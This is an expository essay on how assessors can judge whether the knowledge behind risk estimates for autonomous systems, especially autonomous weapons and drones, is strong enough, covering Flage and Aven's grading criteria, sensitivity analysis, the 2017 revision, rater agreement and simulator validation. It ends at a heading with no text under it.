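# Judging whether an autonomous system is understood well enough for risk analysis

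## What assessors need to understand, and for what decision

Risk analysis means working out what harm an activity could cause, and how likely that harm is, before somebody decides whether to go ahead. An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person directing each one. Driverless cars, crewless ships and drones that pick their own targets are examples. Assessors analyse the risk of such a system and report it to whoever decides on its use. They have to estimate the risk and judge how good the knowledge behind their estimate is.

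An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. Suppose an assessor reports a low probability that such a system will attack the wrong target, and a commander asks what the figure is based on. The report could give the same figure whether it was based on hundreds of trials in the same terrain with the same software or on one simulation and a guess about how civilians in the area dress.

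In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues give a numerical example of such a case. They assign mistaken targeting a probability between 0 and 0.20, based on weak knowledge. An adversarial attack, in which an opponent deliberately tries to make the weapon's software fail, gets a probability between 0.20 and 0.40, based on strong knowledge. They suggest that the two risks could still be equally large. A commander who saw only the probabilities would worry about an attack but not about mistaken targeting.

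### Risk, probability and background knowledge

Risk has no agreed definition. Engineers often start from three questions that Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick posed in 1981: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025) return to these questions in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*. Aven, in *On how to conceptualise and describe risk*, reviews eleven definitions and prefers those that combine consequences with uncertainty about them. Uncertainty alone is not enough. The number of people who will die on a country's roads next year is fairly predictable, but that doesn't make the risk small. Average loss is not enough either, because an expected 0.01 deaths could reflect a small chance of an accident that kills millions.

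Analysts express the uncertainty as P(A|K), the probability of event A given background knowledge K, which consists of the data, models, assumptions and expert judgements that the assessor relied on. Aven interprets a P(A|K) of 0.05 to mean that the assessor is as unsure about A as about drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 5 percent of the balls are red. Under this interpretation, the probability describes the assessor's belief, so two honest assessors with different K can give different probabilities for the same weapon.

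Some analysts instead read a probability as a frequency, meaning the share of missions in which A happens over an endless run of similar missions. That works well enough for a fixed image classifier and a fixed collection of pictures. Aven objects that a frequency needs a stable population of similar situations, and he declines to define one for events such as a terrorist attack. War seems to be the same sort of case, because it is hard to say what an endless run of similar battles would consist of.

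Equal probabilities can hide very different K. Suppose one assessor has watched the weapon in 400 engagements and counted 20 errors. A colleague has watched none, but holds an opinion from experience with other weapons, and gives that opinion the weight of 20 engagements with one error. Both report 0.05. Then ten more engagements bring three errors. Pooling old and new, the assessor with the trials moves to 23 errors in 410, or about 0.056. The colleague with the opinion moves to 4 in 30, or about 0.13. (This is ordinary Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.)

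Counting engagements captures only part of the difference. The 400 trials may all have taken place in summer, or with last year's software, and we can't tell that from the count. K can also be false. In Aven's example, analysts assign a probability of deaths on an offshore platform by assuming that the structure will withstand a certain load, but it fails at a lower one. The Society for Risk Analysis (2015) describes knowledge as the most reliable statements and justified beliefs that people can produce at the time, so knowledge in this sense can turn out to be wrong.

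Assessors need to define the event A as carefully as K. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can have a low or a high probability of harm, depending on whether A is harm in one interaction or harm in at least one interaction during a year. If the error probability is 1 in 10,000 per engagement and errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in 1,000 engagements is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5 percent. But errors may not be independent, because copies of the same software tend to share the same faults. If they do, the average is still 0.1 errors per 1,000 engagements, but the errors come in clusters separated by long stretches without any.

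The role of K is easy to see in autonomous systems that calculate risk as they run. *Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a route planner for crewless ships. At sample points along each candidate route, a Bayesian belief network (a web of linked causes and effects with probabilities attached) estimates how likely a collision or grounding is, and how severe. The planner combines these estimates into a score between 0 and 1 and rejects any stretch of route where the score exceeds a limit. K here includes the structure of the network and the judgements behind its probability tables. Gezer and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not express the uncertainty in K. The score is also calculated as if the hazards were independent, although the network links them through common causes. The planner picks a route by weighing the score against distance and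 changes of heading, and none of the three accounts for doubts about K.

People compress their doubts in much the same way. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, human minds cannot handle a mass of unsettled issues, so people reduce them to a probability, or even a plain belief, so that they can act. A commander probably needs that short form, but somebody has to be able to recover the unsettled issues behind it.

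### Why the knowledge is often thin

For a bridge or a boiler, K contains a design, because engineers specified the parts and can say what each one does. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes advanced AI systems as "grown" instead. Developers fit billions or trillions of internal values to data and have no first-principles blueprint of the resulting logic.

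Learned behaviour often doesn't vary smoothly, so a system that copes with two situations may still fail in one that lies between them. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, cites image classifiers that mistook a tabby cat for an elephant after researchers overlaid a grey texture on the picture, although people still saw a cat. He also cites a Tesla that failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky.

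A narrow operating domain (the place, weather, opponents and tasks for which people intend a system) can make up for much of a system's opacity. Morozov and colleagues report from a 2024 workshop of researchers, companies and regulators that mobile robots have spread quickly in warehouses, where the tasks are clear, while road vehicles and ships have lagged. Railways fall in between. A train takes a long time to stop, so its system must detect what is far ahead, but the structured surroundings of a railway reduce the uncertainty about what is there. Battlefields can rarely be simplified in this way, and Kwik thinks it feasible only in areas under near-complete friendly control. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, or UNIDIR (2021), warns that autonomous systems may not perform in real use as they did in tests, because conflict makes it hard to collect data that match those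 from development.

K also goes out of date. Some systems keep learning after deployment and others receive software updates over the air, so an assessor may have tested a version that no longer exists. Freezing the software prevents this and simplifies testing, but a frozen system cannot adapt when an opponent changes tactics, which is why spam filters keep learning.

Assessors also need to understand how the system interacts with the machines and people around it. A swarm of drones may behave in ways that are hard to predict from the simple instructions each drone follows. Kwik also describes a hypothetical targeting adviser, built on a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots), that performs reliably in tests. In the field, officers under pressure phrase their requests urgently, which shifts the model's answers towards speed at the expense of accuracy, and many of the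 targets the officers approve turn out to be civilians. Tests could miss this problem because testers who aren't under pressure may well phrase their requests more calmly. Kwik cites research in which the phrasing of a request changed such models' output in unforeseen ways.

Opponents can exploit each of these gaps because they choose what the system encounters. An error rate from ordinary trials measures how often the system fails when nobody is trying to make it fail. An opponent who finds a single image that fools the classifier can keep presenting that image. Kwik notes that an attacker can use any weakness, while the defender has to know in advance about the particular one the attacker will use.

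Arthur Holland Michel, who studied these data problems for UNIDIR, called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unforeseeable" seems too strong as a general claim. Blanchard and colleagues point out that hardware and software limit what a machine can do. An assessor who cannot predict what a drone will do may still know how far it can fly and how large its warhead is. Kwik's proposal also depends on failures becoming foreseeable once they have happened, if somebody reports and analyses them.

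### Predicting, explaining and knowing the limits

A commander who asks whether anyone understands the weapon could be asking whether someone can predict what it will do in stated conditions, can explain why it does so, or knows in which conditions the predictions and explanations stop holding. People often have one of these abilities without the others.

In another of Kwik's invented cases, autonomous drones pass extensive tests, including tests with the clothing typical of the region. During a month of operations they kill several civilians, because traditional patterns on local clothes, seen from one angle, trigger a false identification. The testers could predict the drones' behaviour in the conditions they had tried, but could not explain which features of an image led to an identification. If they had been able to, somebody might have noticed that patterns mattered. They also did not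 know where their predictions stopped being reliable, because the tests had not covered that angle.

The swarm is the reverse case, because an engineer can explain every rule that each drone follows and still fail to predict how the swarm will behave. Assessors can also know a system's limits without being able to explain much about how it works. A force can record the conditions of its trials and forbid use outside them. It can also check whether a system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, calls for this test in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026). People disagree about whether good predictions are enough without an explanation. Knowledge of limits is harder to do without, because P(A|K) is informative only while K holds, and somebody has to notice when it no longer does.

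### Well enough for which decision

No assessor will be certain of everything in K, so "well enough" has to be defined for a particular purpose. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) asks what level of predictability and understandability is appropriate for a given use. The Red Cross also treats understanding as a matter of degree when it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain.

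Compare two uses of the same drone. In a supervised trial it flies over a closed range, and an operator can abort each attack. Harm then requires that the drone picks a wrong target and that the operator fails to stop it:

P(harm) = P(wrong pick) × P(operator fails to stop it | wrong pick)

If the assessor puts the probability that the drone picks wrongly at 0.05 and the probability that the safeguards then fail at 0.1, the probability of harm in the trial is 0.005. If the assessor is badly mistaken about the drone and it picks wrongly with probability 0.3, the probability of harm rises to 0.03, on a range without civilians. In unsupervised use, the same mistake raises it from 0.05 to 0.3, possibly in a town. The trial can go ahead even if the assessor understands the drone poorly, provided the assessor understands the operator, the abort link and the fence well.

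That condition is easy to overlook. An operator who has watched a hundred correct picks may stop checking, and participants in the workshop that Morozov and colleagues describe warned of this over-reliance. The 0.1 would then be too low, and assessors would be uncertain about the operator instead of the machine.

One way to generalise is to call knowledge adequate for a decision when resolving the assessor's remaining uncertainty would not change that decision. In the risk matrix (a grid of severity against likelihood) that Blanchard and colleagues sketch, an event of major severity is a low risk when its probability is below 0.20 and a high risk from 0.20 to 0.40. An assessor who can only say that the probability is between 0.05 and 0.35 does not know enough to classify the risk. The same range is enough for an event of minimal severity, because the matrix rates that risk as negligible at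 every probability. Blanchard and colleagues accept the implication that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

If the decision cannot wait for better knowledge, someone has to choose which end of the range to act on. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that using the upper end is more cautious, while using the lower end avoids restrictions that may prove needless. The assessor should report the range in either case. *Understanding the implications of low knowledge and high uncertainty in risk studies* (Thekdi and Aven, 2023) warns that people may question the credibility of even a high-quality analysis if it was based on limited knowledge.

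When the standard for understanding a system depends on the decision, people under pressure can lower it. A commander who urgently wants a drone may judge the available knowledge adequate because of the urgency. Boothby, in the Lieber Institute essay, expects states that are fighting for survival to pursue promising weapons vigorously. He also thinks that the required trustworthiness should depend on a system's function and the consequences of failure, up to absolute confidence for a decision to use a nuclear weapon. As a partial remedy, he proposes that states set the required level for each class of system in national policy, so that testers have a standard to test against. The law of armed conflict tolerates uncertainty, but on Kwik's reading it also requires commanders to have the minimum knowledge needed for a reasoned choice and expects them to reduce uncertainty where feasible.

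Assessors judge the strength of a particular K by checking whether the models predict the system's behaviour, how much relevant data there is, whether the assumptions are reasonable, whether experts agree, and whether anyone has searched for any behaviour the analysis left out. Blanchard and colleagues take these five checks from Aven's work and apply them to autonomous weapons. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) reproduces the first four as grading criteria for evaluating AI.

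## Grading the knowledge behind a risk estimate

*Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis* (Flage and Aven, 2009) proposed three grades for the knowledge behind a probability and four criteria for choosing between them. The grades originally described the uncertainty, as minor, moderate or significant. Aven and others later reversed the scale to grade the knowledge as strong, medium or weak.

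| Criterion | Strong knowledge (all four must hold) | Weak knowledge (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomena and models | People understand the phenomena well and know that the models predict with the required accuracy | People do not understand the phenomena well, and have no models or expect poor predictions from them |
| Data | There is much reliable data | There is no data, or it is unreliable |
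| Assumptions | The assumptions seem very reasonable | The assumptions are strong simplifications |
| Expert agreement | Experts broadly agree | Experts do not agree |

Cases between the two columns count as medium, for example when people understand the phenomena well but have only crude models. Flage and Aven offer these descriptions as a guideline and leave the classification to the analyst's judgement.

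Suppose a drone has flown 400 trials, a simulator has predicted the results closely, and the experts agree. If the assessors have also assumed that civilians will stay out of the target area at night, and that assumption is a strong simplification, the knowledge behind the risk estimate is still weak.

A single assumption can greatly change a well-measured result. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* gives an example from a dataset of about 9 million data points, in which language models ranked job applicants' CVs. A common rule of thumb treats a selection as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is below 80 percent of another's. One model broke this rule in 55 percent of rankings when the researchers compared white and Black men. When they used a threshold of about 67 percent, which they derived from statistical significance, the share fell to 21 percent. The choice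 of threshold changed the share by almost 35 percentage points, even though the data fixed each share to within about 1.3 points.

### Pairing the grade with sensitivity

In the 2009 scheme, analysts grade individual factors in K rather than the whole estimate. One of Flage and Aven's examples is the risk of an explosion on an offshore platform. Analysts need the probability that leaking gas will ignite, which depends on how the gas spreads, but they have only a crude model of the spread and little confidence in it. The resulting probability expresses what the analysts believe given K, so Flage and Aven do not describe it as uncertain. They want the analysts to report the spread of the gas next to the probability, as a factor that could make the real outcome surprising.

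How much a factor matters also depends on sensitivity, which is how easily a change in the factor changes the conclusion. Sensitivity is significant if a relatively small change in the assumed value would alter the conclusion, for instance by raising the risk above an acceptance limit. It is moderate if only a relatively large change would do so, and minor if the change would have to be unrealistically large. A poorly understood factor may therefore have little effect on the risk.

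Take a drone that picks a wrong target in 2 percent of engagements in clear air and, at a guess, in 32 percent of engagements in dust. If a tenth of engagements take place in dust, the overall probability of a wrong pick is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.32 = 0.05

Suppose the commander will accept any overall failure probability below 0.20. Even if the drone failed every time in dust, the overall probability would be only 0.118, so the guessed 32 percent failure rate in dust cannot change the decision by itself. The share of engagements in dust would have to rise from 10 to 60 percent to change it. But varying one factor at a time can miss a problem. If 30 percent of engagements are in dust and the drone fails in 70 percent of those, the overall probability is 0.224, although neither change alone would reach the limit.

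Flage and Aven repeat the exercise for vulnerability, meaning the possible consequences once an initial event has happened, and the uncertainty about them. If a drone almost never strays over a town, uncertainty about how many people are outdoors there hardly affects the risk, but it greatly affects the vulnerability, because that number helps determine how many would die if the drone did stray.

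Blanchard and colleagues leave out the sensitivity test when they apply the criteria to autonomous weapons, so a weak grade in their version may concern something that could not change the decision.

### The fifth criterion

A team can satisfy all four criteria and still miss something that people outside the team know. Aven later added a fifth criterion, which is whether anyone has examined the knowledge for possible surprises. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) combines strength-of-knowledge grades with risk matrices and gives special attention to potential surprises relative to current knowledge.

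Other sources restate the criterion differently. Blanchard and colleagues, citing Aven, write of evaluating the base knowledge for unexpected events. *Assessing the Strength of Knowledge*, an online guide, counts knowledge as weak if nobody has scrutinised it thoroughly, because the analysts may then overlook "unknown knowns", facts that somebody else knows but they do not. For instance, maintenance crews may know that a drone's camera drifts in the cold, but nobody on the assessment team has asked them.

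The difference in wording matters because nobody can certify that no unexpected events remain, but an assessor can find out whether the team consulted people outside it. A quality checklist from the Society for Risk Analysis (SRA, 2020) includes knowledge held outside the analysis group and events that analysts may have disregarded as too unlikely because of their assumptions. An assessor can go through a list of dismissed events and look for the assumption behind each dismissal. The criterion is therefore easiest to apply by asking whether the team searched properly for unexpected events.

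In 2014 Abrahamsen and colleagues gave the worst grade to any risk whose consequences could differ greatly from those expected. Goerlandt and Reniers (2016), in *On the assessment of uncertainty in risk diagrams*, objected that this mixes doubts about the evidence with the potential for surprise and can hide where people disagree. The objection seems to apply to the fifth criterion too, since it also counts surprises toward the overall grade. A commander who sees only the word "weak" cannot tell whether the drone needs more trials or someone needs to look for hazards the team has missed.

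### Overlapping grades and the 2017 revision

Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, also argued that the grades overlap. They listed the 16 combinations of good and poor ratings for four kinds of evidence and found that only two, all good and all poor, have an unambiguous grade. They thought an assessor could defend either the medium or the worst grade for the other 14. In their example, an estimate has reasonable assumptions and agreement among experts, but no data and poor models. One assessor calls the uncertainty significant because at least one condition for that grade holds, while another calls it moderate because the evidence is mixed.

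Grading mixed evidence as medium seems strained, since the scheme assigns the worst grade when "one or more" of its conditions hold. But published papers have misstated this rule. A 2012 paper by Amundrud and Aven used "one or more" for the best grade as well as the worst, so mixed evidence could qualify for both. In 2015, Goerlandt and Montewka instead required all the conditions for the worst grade, which makes 14 of the 16 cases medium. Goerlandt and Reniers apologised for the mistake. Since specialists have misstated the rule, assessors in a hurry may well do so too.

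Flage and Aven acknowledged the ambiguity and revised the scheme in 2017. Assessors now grade each criterion as strong, medium or weak, and the overall grade is the lowest of the four:

overall grade = min(models, data, assumptions, experts)

With three grades for each of four criteria, there are 3^4 = 81 combinations. Only the combination with four strong grades is strong overall. A combination is medium if it has at least one medium grade and no weak ones, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 combinations. The other 65 contain a weak grade and are weak overall. The published table, as Goerlandt and Reniers reproduce it, numbers the medium combinations 2 to 17 and the weak ones 18 to 81, which would make 16 medium and 64 weak. The table probably counts the all-strong combination again among the medium ones.

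Treating the fifth criterion in the same way gives 243 combinations, of which 1 is strong, 31 are medium and 211 are weak. These counts do not predict how often each grade will occur, because some combinations are more common than others. For example, poor data and poor models tend to go together. But each added criterion makes it harder to get a strong grade and easier to get a weak one.

### Whether one weak item should decide the grade

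Goerlandt and Reniers think that many analysts would call knowledge strong overall if the data were the only weak part. This seems too generous for autonomous systems, because assessors need data from the real system to find out whether a model deserves a strong grade.

An estimate that depends on every piece of its evidence should receive the lowest grade given to any piece. If developers built a simulator on bad sensor data, its predictions will be bad, and agreement among experts who have seen only the simulator does not make them more reliable. Other estimates have several independent supports. If an error rate comes from 400 field trials in the right terrain, a crude simulator that was not used in the estimate should not lower its grade.

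Goerlandt and Reniers give an example of how the rule can go wrong. Two analysts have equally strong data, assumptions and expert statements. One uses no model and gets a strong grade, because Aven's later wording applies the criteria only "whenever they are relevant". The other adds a crude model and gets a weak grade. An analyst could therefore improve the grade by deleting a model. Missing data create a similar loophole, because an analyst can either count them as weak or declare data irrelevant and ignore the criterion. Assessors could mostly prevent this by listing the evidence the estimate needs before they grade any of it.

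The 2017 revision specifies how to combine the four grades, but assessors still have to choose them. One assessor may regard 400 trials as "much reliable data" while another wants 4,000. Goerlandt and Reniers also find it unclear what belongs under assumptions, because models and expert judgements both contain them. Data depend on assumptions too, since accident investigators with different theories of how accidents happen look for different causes. An assessor who doubts a simulator's treatment of low light could mark down the model, the assumptions or both. Marking down both rather than one makes no difference to the overall grade under the lowest-grade rule, but an average would count the same doubt twice.

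Goerlandt and Reniers (2016) propose replacing the overall grade with a separate traffic light for each kind of evidence, with grey for any kind that doesn't apply. Some of their definitions are more exact than Flage and Aven's. A judgement is strong if more than 75 percent of peers support it, medium if 25 to 75 percent do, and weak if fewer do. Analysts can also grade the evidence for the probability separately from the evidence for the consequences. In shipping, for example, the probability of a collision may be highly uncertain even though simulations predict the damage accurately.

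Separate grades let the commander decide how much each weakness matters, but a commander who wants to use the drone can focus on the favorable grades. Goerlandt and Reniers concede that analysts may interpret their descriptions differently too, and that separate grades may be harder to use in practice.

Bani-Mustafa, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *A practical approach for evaluating the strength of knowledge*, calculate a number instead. Their method, for risk models of nuclear power plants, uses three attributes: assumptions, data and understanding of the phenomena. They divide these into finer attributes that assessors can score with written guidelines. The weights come from people comparing attributes two at a time, using the Analytic Hierarchy Process. To keep the work manageable, they first reduce the plant's risk model to fewer basic events. They score the knowledge behind each event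 and combine the scores into a weighted average for the whole model. They applied the method to external flooding and to events inside the plant.

A weighted average lets strong evidence compensate for weak evidence. Suppose the three attributes have equal weight and are scored from 1 for weak to 3 for strong. Scores of 3, 3 and 1 average 2.33, as do scores of 2, 2 and 3, but under the lowest-grade rule the first set is weak and the second is medium. The average hides a serious problem if the 1 belongs to an assumption on which the whole estimate depends, while the lowest-grade rule exaggerates the problem if the 1 belongs to a minor source of data. Well-chosen weights can reduce the error, but choosing them requires knowing which attributes matter for each estimate. A figure such as 2.33 may also look more exact than the judgements behind it.

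### Raising the risk because the knowledge is weak

Some analysts let the grade change the risk rating. In 2013 Amundrud and colleagues recommended moving a risk up one category if the knowledge behind it is medium or weak. Goerlandt and Reniers point out that 80 of the 81 combinations would then trigger a move. With three risk ratings and three grades of knowledge, five of the nine results are high, three are medium and only one is low. A medium risk with weak knowledge gets the same rating as a high risk with strong knowledge, although the medium risk may call for more trials and the high one for a safeguard.

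Blanchard and colleagues follow Aven in adjusting the probability instead. In their example of mistaken targeting, weak knowledge can make a probability between 0 and 0.20 equivalent to one between 0.20 and 0.40. The effect on the rating depends on their matrix, which they present as an initial framework:

| Severity of harm | 0–0.20 | 0.20–0.40 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
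| Major | Low | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Serious | Negligible | High | High | Extreme | Extreme |
| Moderate | Negligible | Low | High | High | High |
| Light | Negligible | Negligible | Low | High | High |
| Minimal | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |

If mistaken targeting would do serious harm, moving the risk one probability band to the right raises its rating from negligible to high, skipping low. The same move raises a risk of moderate harm from negligible to low and leaves the rating for light harm unchanged. Blanchard and colleagues do not give a general rule for how far to move a risk. If weak knowledge always moved it by one band, 8 of the 20 possible moves in the matrix would change the rating and 12 would not. The same doubt can therefore change a decision substantially or have no effect, depending on where the matrix's boundaries are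 set. The bands are also so wide that probabilities of 0.001 and 0.19 fall in the same one, and moving a probability of 0.001 into the next band multiplies it by at least 200.

Whether an adjustment is justified depends on what the probability already includes. An assessor might think there is an 80 percent chance that a drone errs in 2 percent of engagements and a 20 percent chance that it errs in 17 percent. The probability of an error in the next engagement is then

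0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.05

This figure already contains the assessor's doubts about the error rate. If the commander moves it up a band because the knowledge is weak, those doubts count twice. Other assessors calculate a probability as if all their assumptions were true. That probability leaves out doubts about the assumptions, so some correction is reasonable, although there is no particular reason for it to be one band.

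Weak knowledge can call for caution even when the probability needs no correction. If the assessor knew that the drone erred in exactly 5 percent of engagements, and errors were independent, the probability of ten or more errors in 100 engagements would be about 3 percent. If the assessor is instead unsure whether the error rate is 2 or 17 percent, that probability is about 20 percent. A commander planning 100 engagements then has good reason to worry more, although the probability of an error in the next engagement is 0.05 in both cases. The assessor could convey this by reporting both possible error rates and how likely each is, without raising the 0.05.

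Moving risks upward also puts new systems at a disadvantage, because older ones usually have longer records. If a new weapon would make fewer mistakes than the one it replaces, refusing it could lead to avoidable deaths. Blanchard and colleagues similarly warn that overregulation could prevent autonomous weapons from improving compliance with the laws of war.

Analysts can avoid double counting by reporting the grade next to the risk. Goerlandt and Reniers describe bubble diagrams in which a bubble's position shows an event's probability and expected consequences, and its size shows the uncertainty in the evidence. The SRA checklist includes telling decision makers where limited knowledge calls for risk management strategies that account for it. A commander who learns that a risk looks negligible but that the knowledge behind the estimate is weak could order more trials or keep an operator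 in control for now.

### Whether assessors agree on the grades

Apparently no one has published an experiment in which several assessors independently graded the same risk estimate with Flage and Aven's criteria. Goerlandt and Reniers suggest as a plausible hypothesis that the grades would differ greatly, because people interpret verbal expressions of probability differently.

The closest evidence comes from American intelligence agencies, which grade their analysts' reports against written criteria, including how well a report describes its sources, expresses uncertainty and separates evidence from assumptions. In an experiment at the University of Melbourne, fifteen people with experience of marking essays trained together for two hours, then applied eight of the criteria to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation,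 which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as raters give the same report more similar scores. It was 0.37 for single raters, which is poor by the usual convention. It rose to 0.61, or good, when the scores of three raters were averaged, and to 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

Much of the shortfall came from one criterion, which covered visual information such as charts. Dropping its scores raised the figure for three raters to 0.76, a level that otherwise took six raters to reach. A vague criterion in the risk scheme could have a similar effect, and "the assumptions seem very reasonable" may be one.

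The comparison is limited because the raters were humanities graduates, not risk analysts, and they judged the quality of reasoning rather than the strength of knowledge behind a probability. They also added up their scores, so a mark that was too low on one criterion could offset one that was too high on another. Under the lowest-grade rule, a single mistaken weak grade makes the whole estimate weak. Suppose none of the four criteria deserves a weak grade, but each assessor wrongly gives one to any criterion 10 percent of the time, independently. A single assessor then grades the whole estimate weak with probability 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34 percent, and two assessors disagree about whether it is weak 45 percent of the time.

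If three assessors take the majority view on each criterion before combining the grades, the probability of a mistaken weak grade falls from 34 to about 11 percent. This assumes their mistakes are independent. Assessors who trained together or relied on the same test report may make the same mistake, and a majority vote will not correct it.

### Whether the grades help anyone

Risk analysts seem to want such grades. In *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, Thekdi and Aven (2025) asked analysts which of several statements about a risk they preferred and found most informative, trustworthy and justified. The analysts favoured statements that included judgements about uncertainty and the strength of knowledge as well as probabilities. But one of the two researchers had helped to devise the grades, and they surveyed analysts rather than the people who have to act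 on an analysis. A preference for a statement also does not show that it leads to better decisions.

The 2022 edition of Denmark's national risk profile rates threats from serious to extreme but does not grade the knowledge behind the ratings. The Danish Emergency Management Agency compiled it with experts from other agencies, and authorities and companies use the profile to choose which threats to prepare for. Taarup (2025), in *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, objects that readers cannot tell how strong the knowledge behind each rating is. Experts have many recent cases of extreme weather and animal disease to learn from, but few or none from Denmark for nuclear accidents or space weather. Taarup also sees a bias towards whatever threat is most prominent at the time. The agency prepared the profile during the COVID-19 pandemic and rated highly virulent diseases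 as having the most extreme consequences.

Taarup did not test whether grades would have changed what readers did. He doubts that grades can be objective, and argues that whether knowledge counts as strong or weak depends on the observer rather than the evidence. This goes too far for facts anyone can check, such as the number of trials a drone has flown, but is more convincing for judgements such as whether an assumption is reasonable.

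Evaluations of AI often lack this information too. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed 22 studies of hiring software and found none that formally described the uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Of 28 sets of results, 21 were single figures with no measure of how much they might vary. The paper also warns against taking a weak grade as a sign of a poor assessment. Careful assessors with little data will report weak knowledge, and their work may be better than that of a team that has more data but hides its assumptions. If commanders blame assessors for weak grades, the assessors have a reason to write "medium" instead.

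## Checking whether models predict the system

Flage and Aven's first criterion allows a strong grade only if people know that their models predict with the required accuracy. Assessors check this through validation, comparing a model's predictions with what the real system does. For a vehicle or drone, the model is usually a simulator, a program that calculates how the machine would move and what its sensors would detect. For a chatbot, it may be a statistical formula that estimates which questions the chatbot will get right.

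### Validation step by step

Suppose a force wants to fly a drone past a village while an opponent jams satellite navigation. The drone drifts off course without satellite signals, so planners want to use a simulator to decide how far the route should stay from the houses. The assessors start by writing down this use, because nobody can validate a simulator for every purpose at once. One that predicts drift well may be useless for predicting whether the drone's camera will recognise a truck.

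Next, the assessors set the accuracy that the decision requires. If the planners leave a margin of 200 metres and the drone typically drifts 100, a simulator error of 10 metres would not affect the decision, but an error of 120 metres could put the drone over the houses. The assessors might require that the simulator not understate the average drift by more than 20 metres, and that its 90 percent intervals (ranges that should contain the outcome nine times out of ten) contain the outcome in at least 85 percent of trials. They need to set these limits before they see any results, or they may choose limits that the simulator happens to meet.

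The predictions also have to come before the observations. A simulator has many settings, such as the strength of gusts and the noise in each sensor, and an engineer who knows how the trials went can adjust them until the simulator reproduces the results. Tuning a simulator this way is fine, but the trials used for tuning can't also be used to test its predictions.

Then the team flies the drone with the software version it intends to use and measures the drift with an instrument that jamming does not affect. The instrument's own error limits what the team can learn. If a ground tracker is off by 15 metres, the team can't tell from one flight whether the simulator was off by 10.

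### Measuring the error

The signed error is the observed value minus the predicted one. If the simulator predicts a drift of 100 metres and the drone drifts 130, the signed error is +30 metres, meaning the drone drifted further than predicted. Signed errors can cancel out when averaged. Errors of −40, −20, +20 and +40 metres average zero, although the simulator was off by 30 metres on average. Assessors therefore report both the mean signed error, which shows whether the simulator tends to predict too much or too little drift, and the mean absolute error, which gives the average size of the errors regardless of sign.

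Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the predicted intervals. Suppose the simulator gives a 90 percent interval for each of 40 live trials, and 27 outcomes fall inside instead of the expected 36. Coverage is 67.5 percent, so the simulator is overconfident. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if the intervals really had 90 percent coverage and the trials were independent, 27 or fewer outcomes would fall inside in about one of every 11,000 such sets of trials. With only 40 trials, the true coverage could plausibly be anywhere from 52 to 80 percent, but that whole range is below the required 85.

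The assessors should also check how many of the 13 misses fall above the interval and how many fall below it. A 90 percent interval normally leaves 5 percent of trials on each side, or two in 40. If 12 of the misses are above the interval, the drone exceeded the upper limit in 30 percent of trials. Planners who used that limit to set the gap would see the drone drift beyond it six times as often as they had planned for. If the engineers then found that the simulated gusts were too weak and strengthened them, they would need new flights to validate the corrected simulator. Assessors also need to report how wide the intervals are, because an interval from zero to ten kilometres would contain almost any drift and give good coverage for that reason alone.

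Some predictions concern events that either happen or don't, such as the drone losing its radio link. Assessors can score these with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A prediction of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the sum if the link holds and 0.81 if it fails. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The score needs a baseline. If the link fails in 10 percent of flights, always predicting 0.1 scores 0.09, so a simulator that scores 0.09 predicts no better than the failure rate alone. The same score works for probabilities from experts.

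### Carrying the result over to untested conditions

The team still has to decide whether the result applies in conditions it has not tested. Engineers faced this problem in 2003, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. They used a program called Crater to estimate the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the foam was hundreds of times larger than the pieces whose impacts Crater was based on. Crater predicted that the foam could go through the full depth of the tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater usually overestimated the damage from small pieces, but they had no evidence that it did the same for large ones. The shuttle broke up on re-entry, although the fatal damage was to the wing's leading edge, not the tiles.

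Physics sometimes justifies trusting predictions for conditions slightly beyond those tested. The wind's force on a drone grows roughly with the square of the wind speed, so an assessor with trials at 8 metres per second has some reason to trust a prediction at 10, where the force is about 1.6 times as large. No comparable law describes a learned image classifier. An assessor may therefore accept the simulator's predictions of flight in stronger wind but reject its predictions of what the drone will recognise in thicker dust.

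### Grading a simulator's credibility

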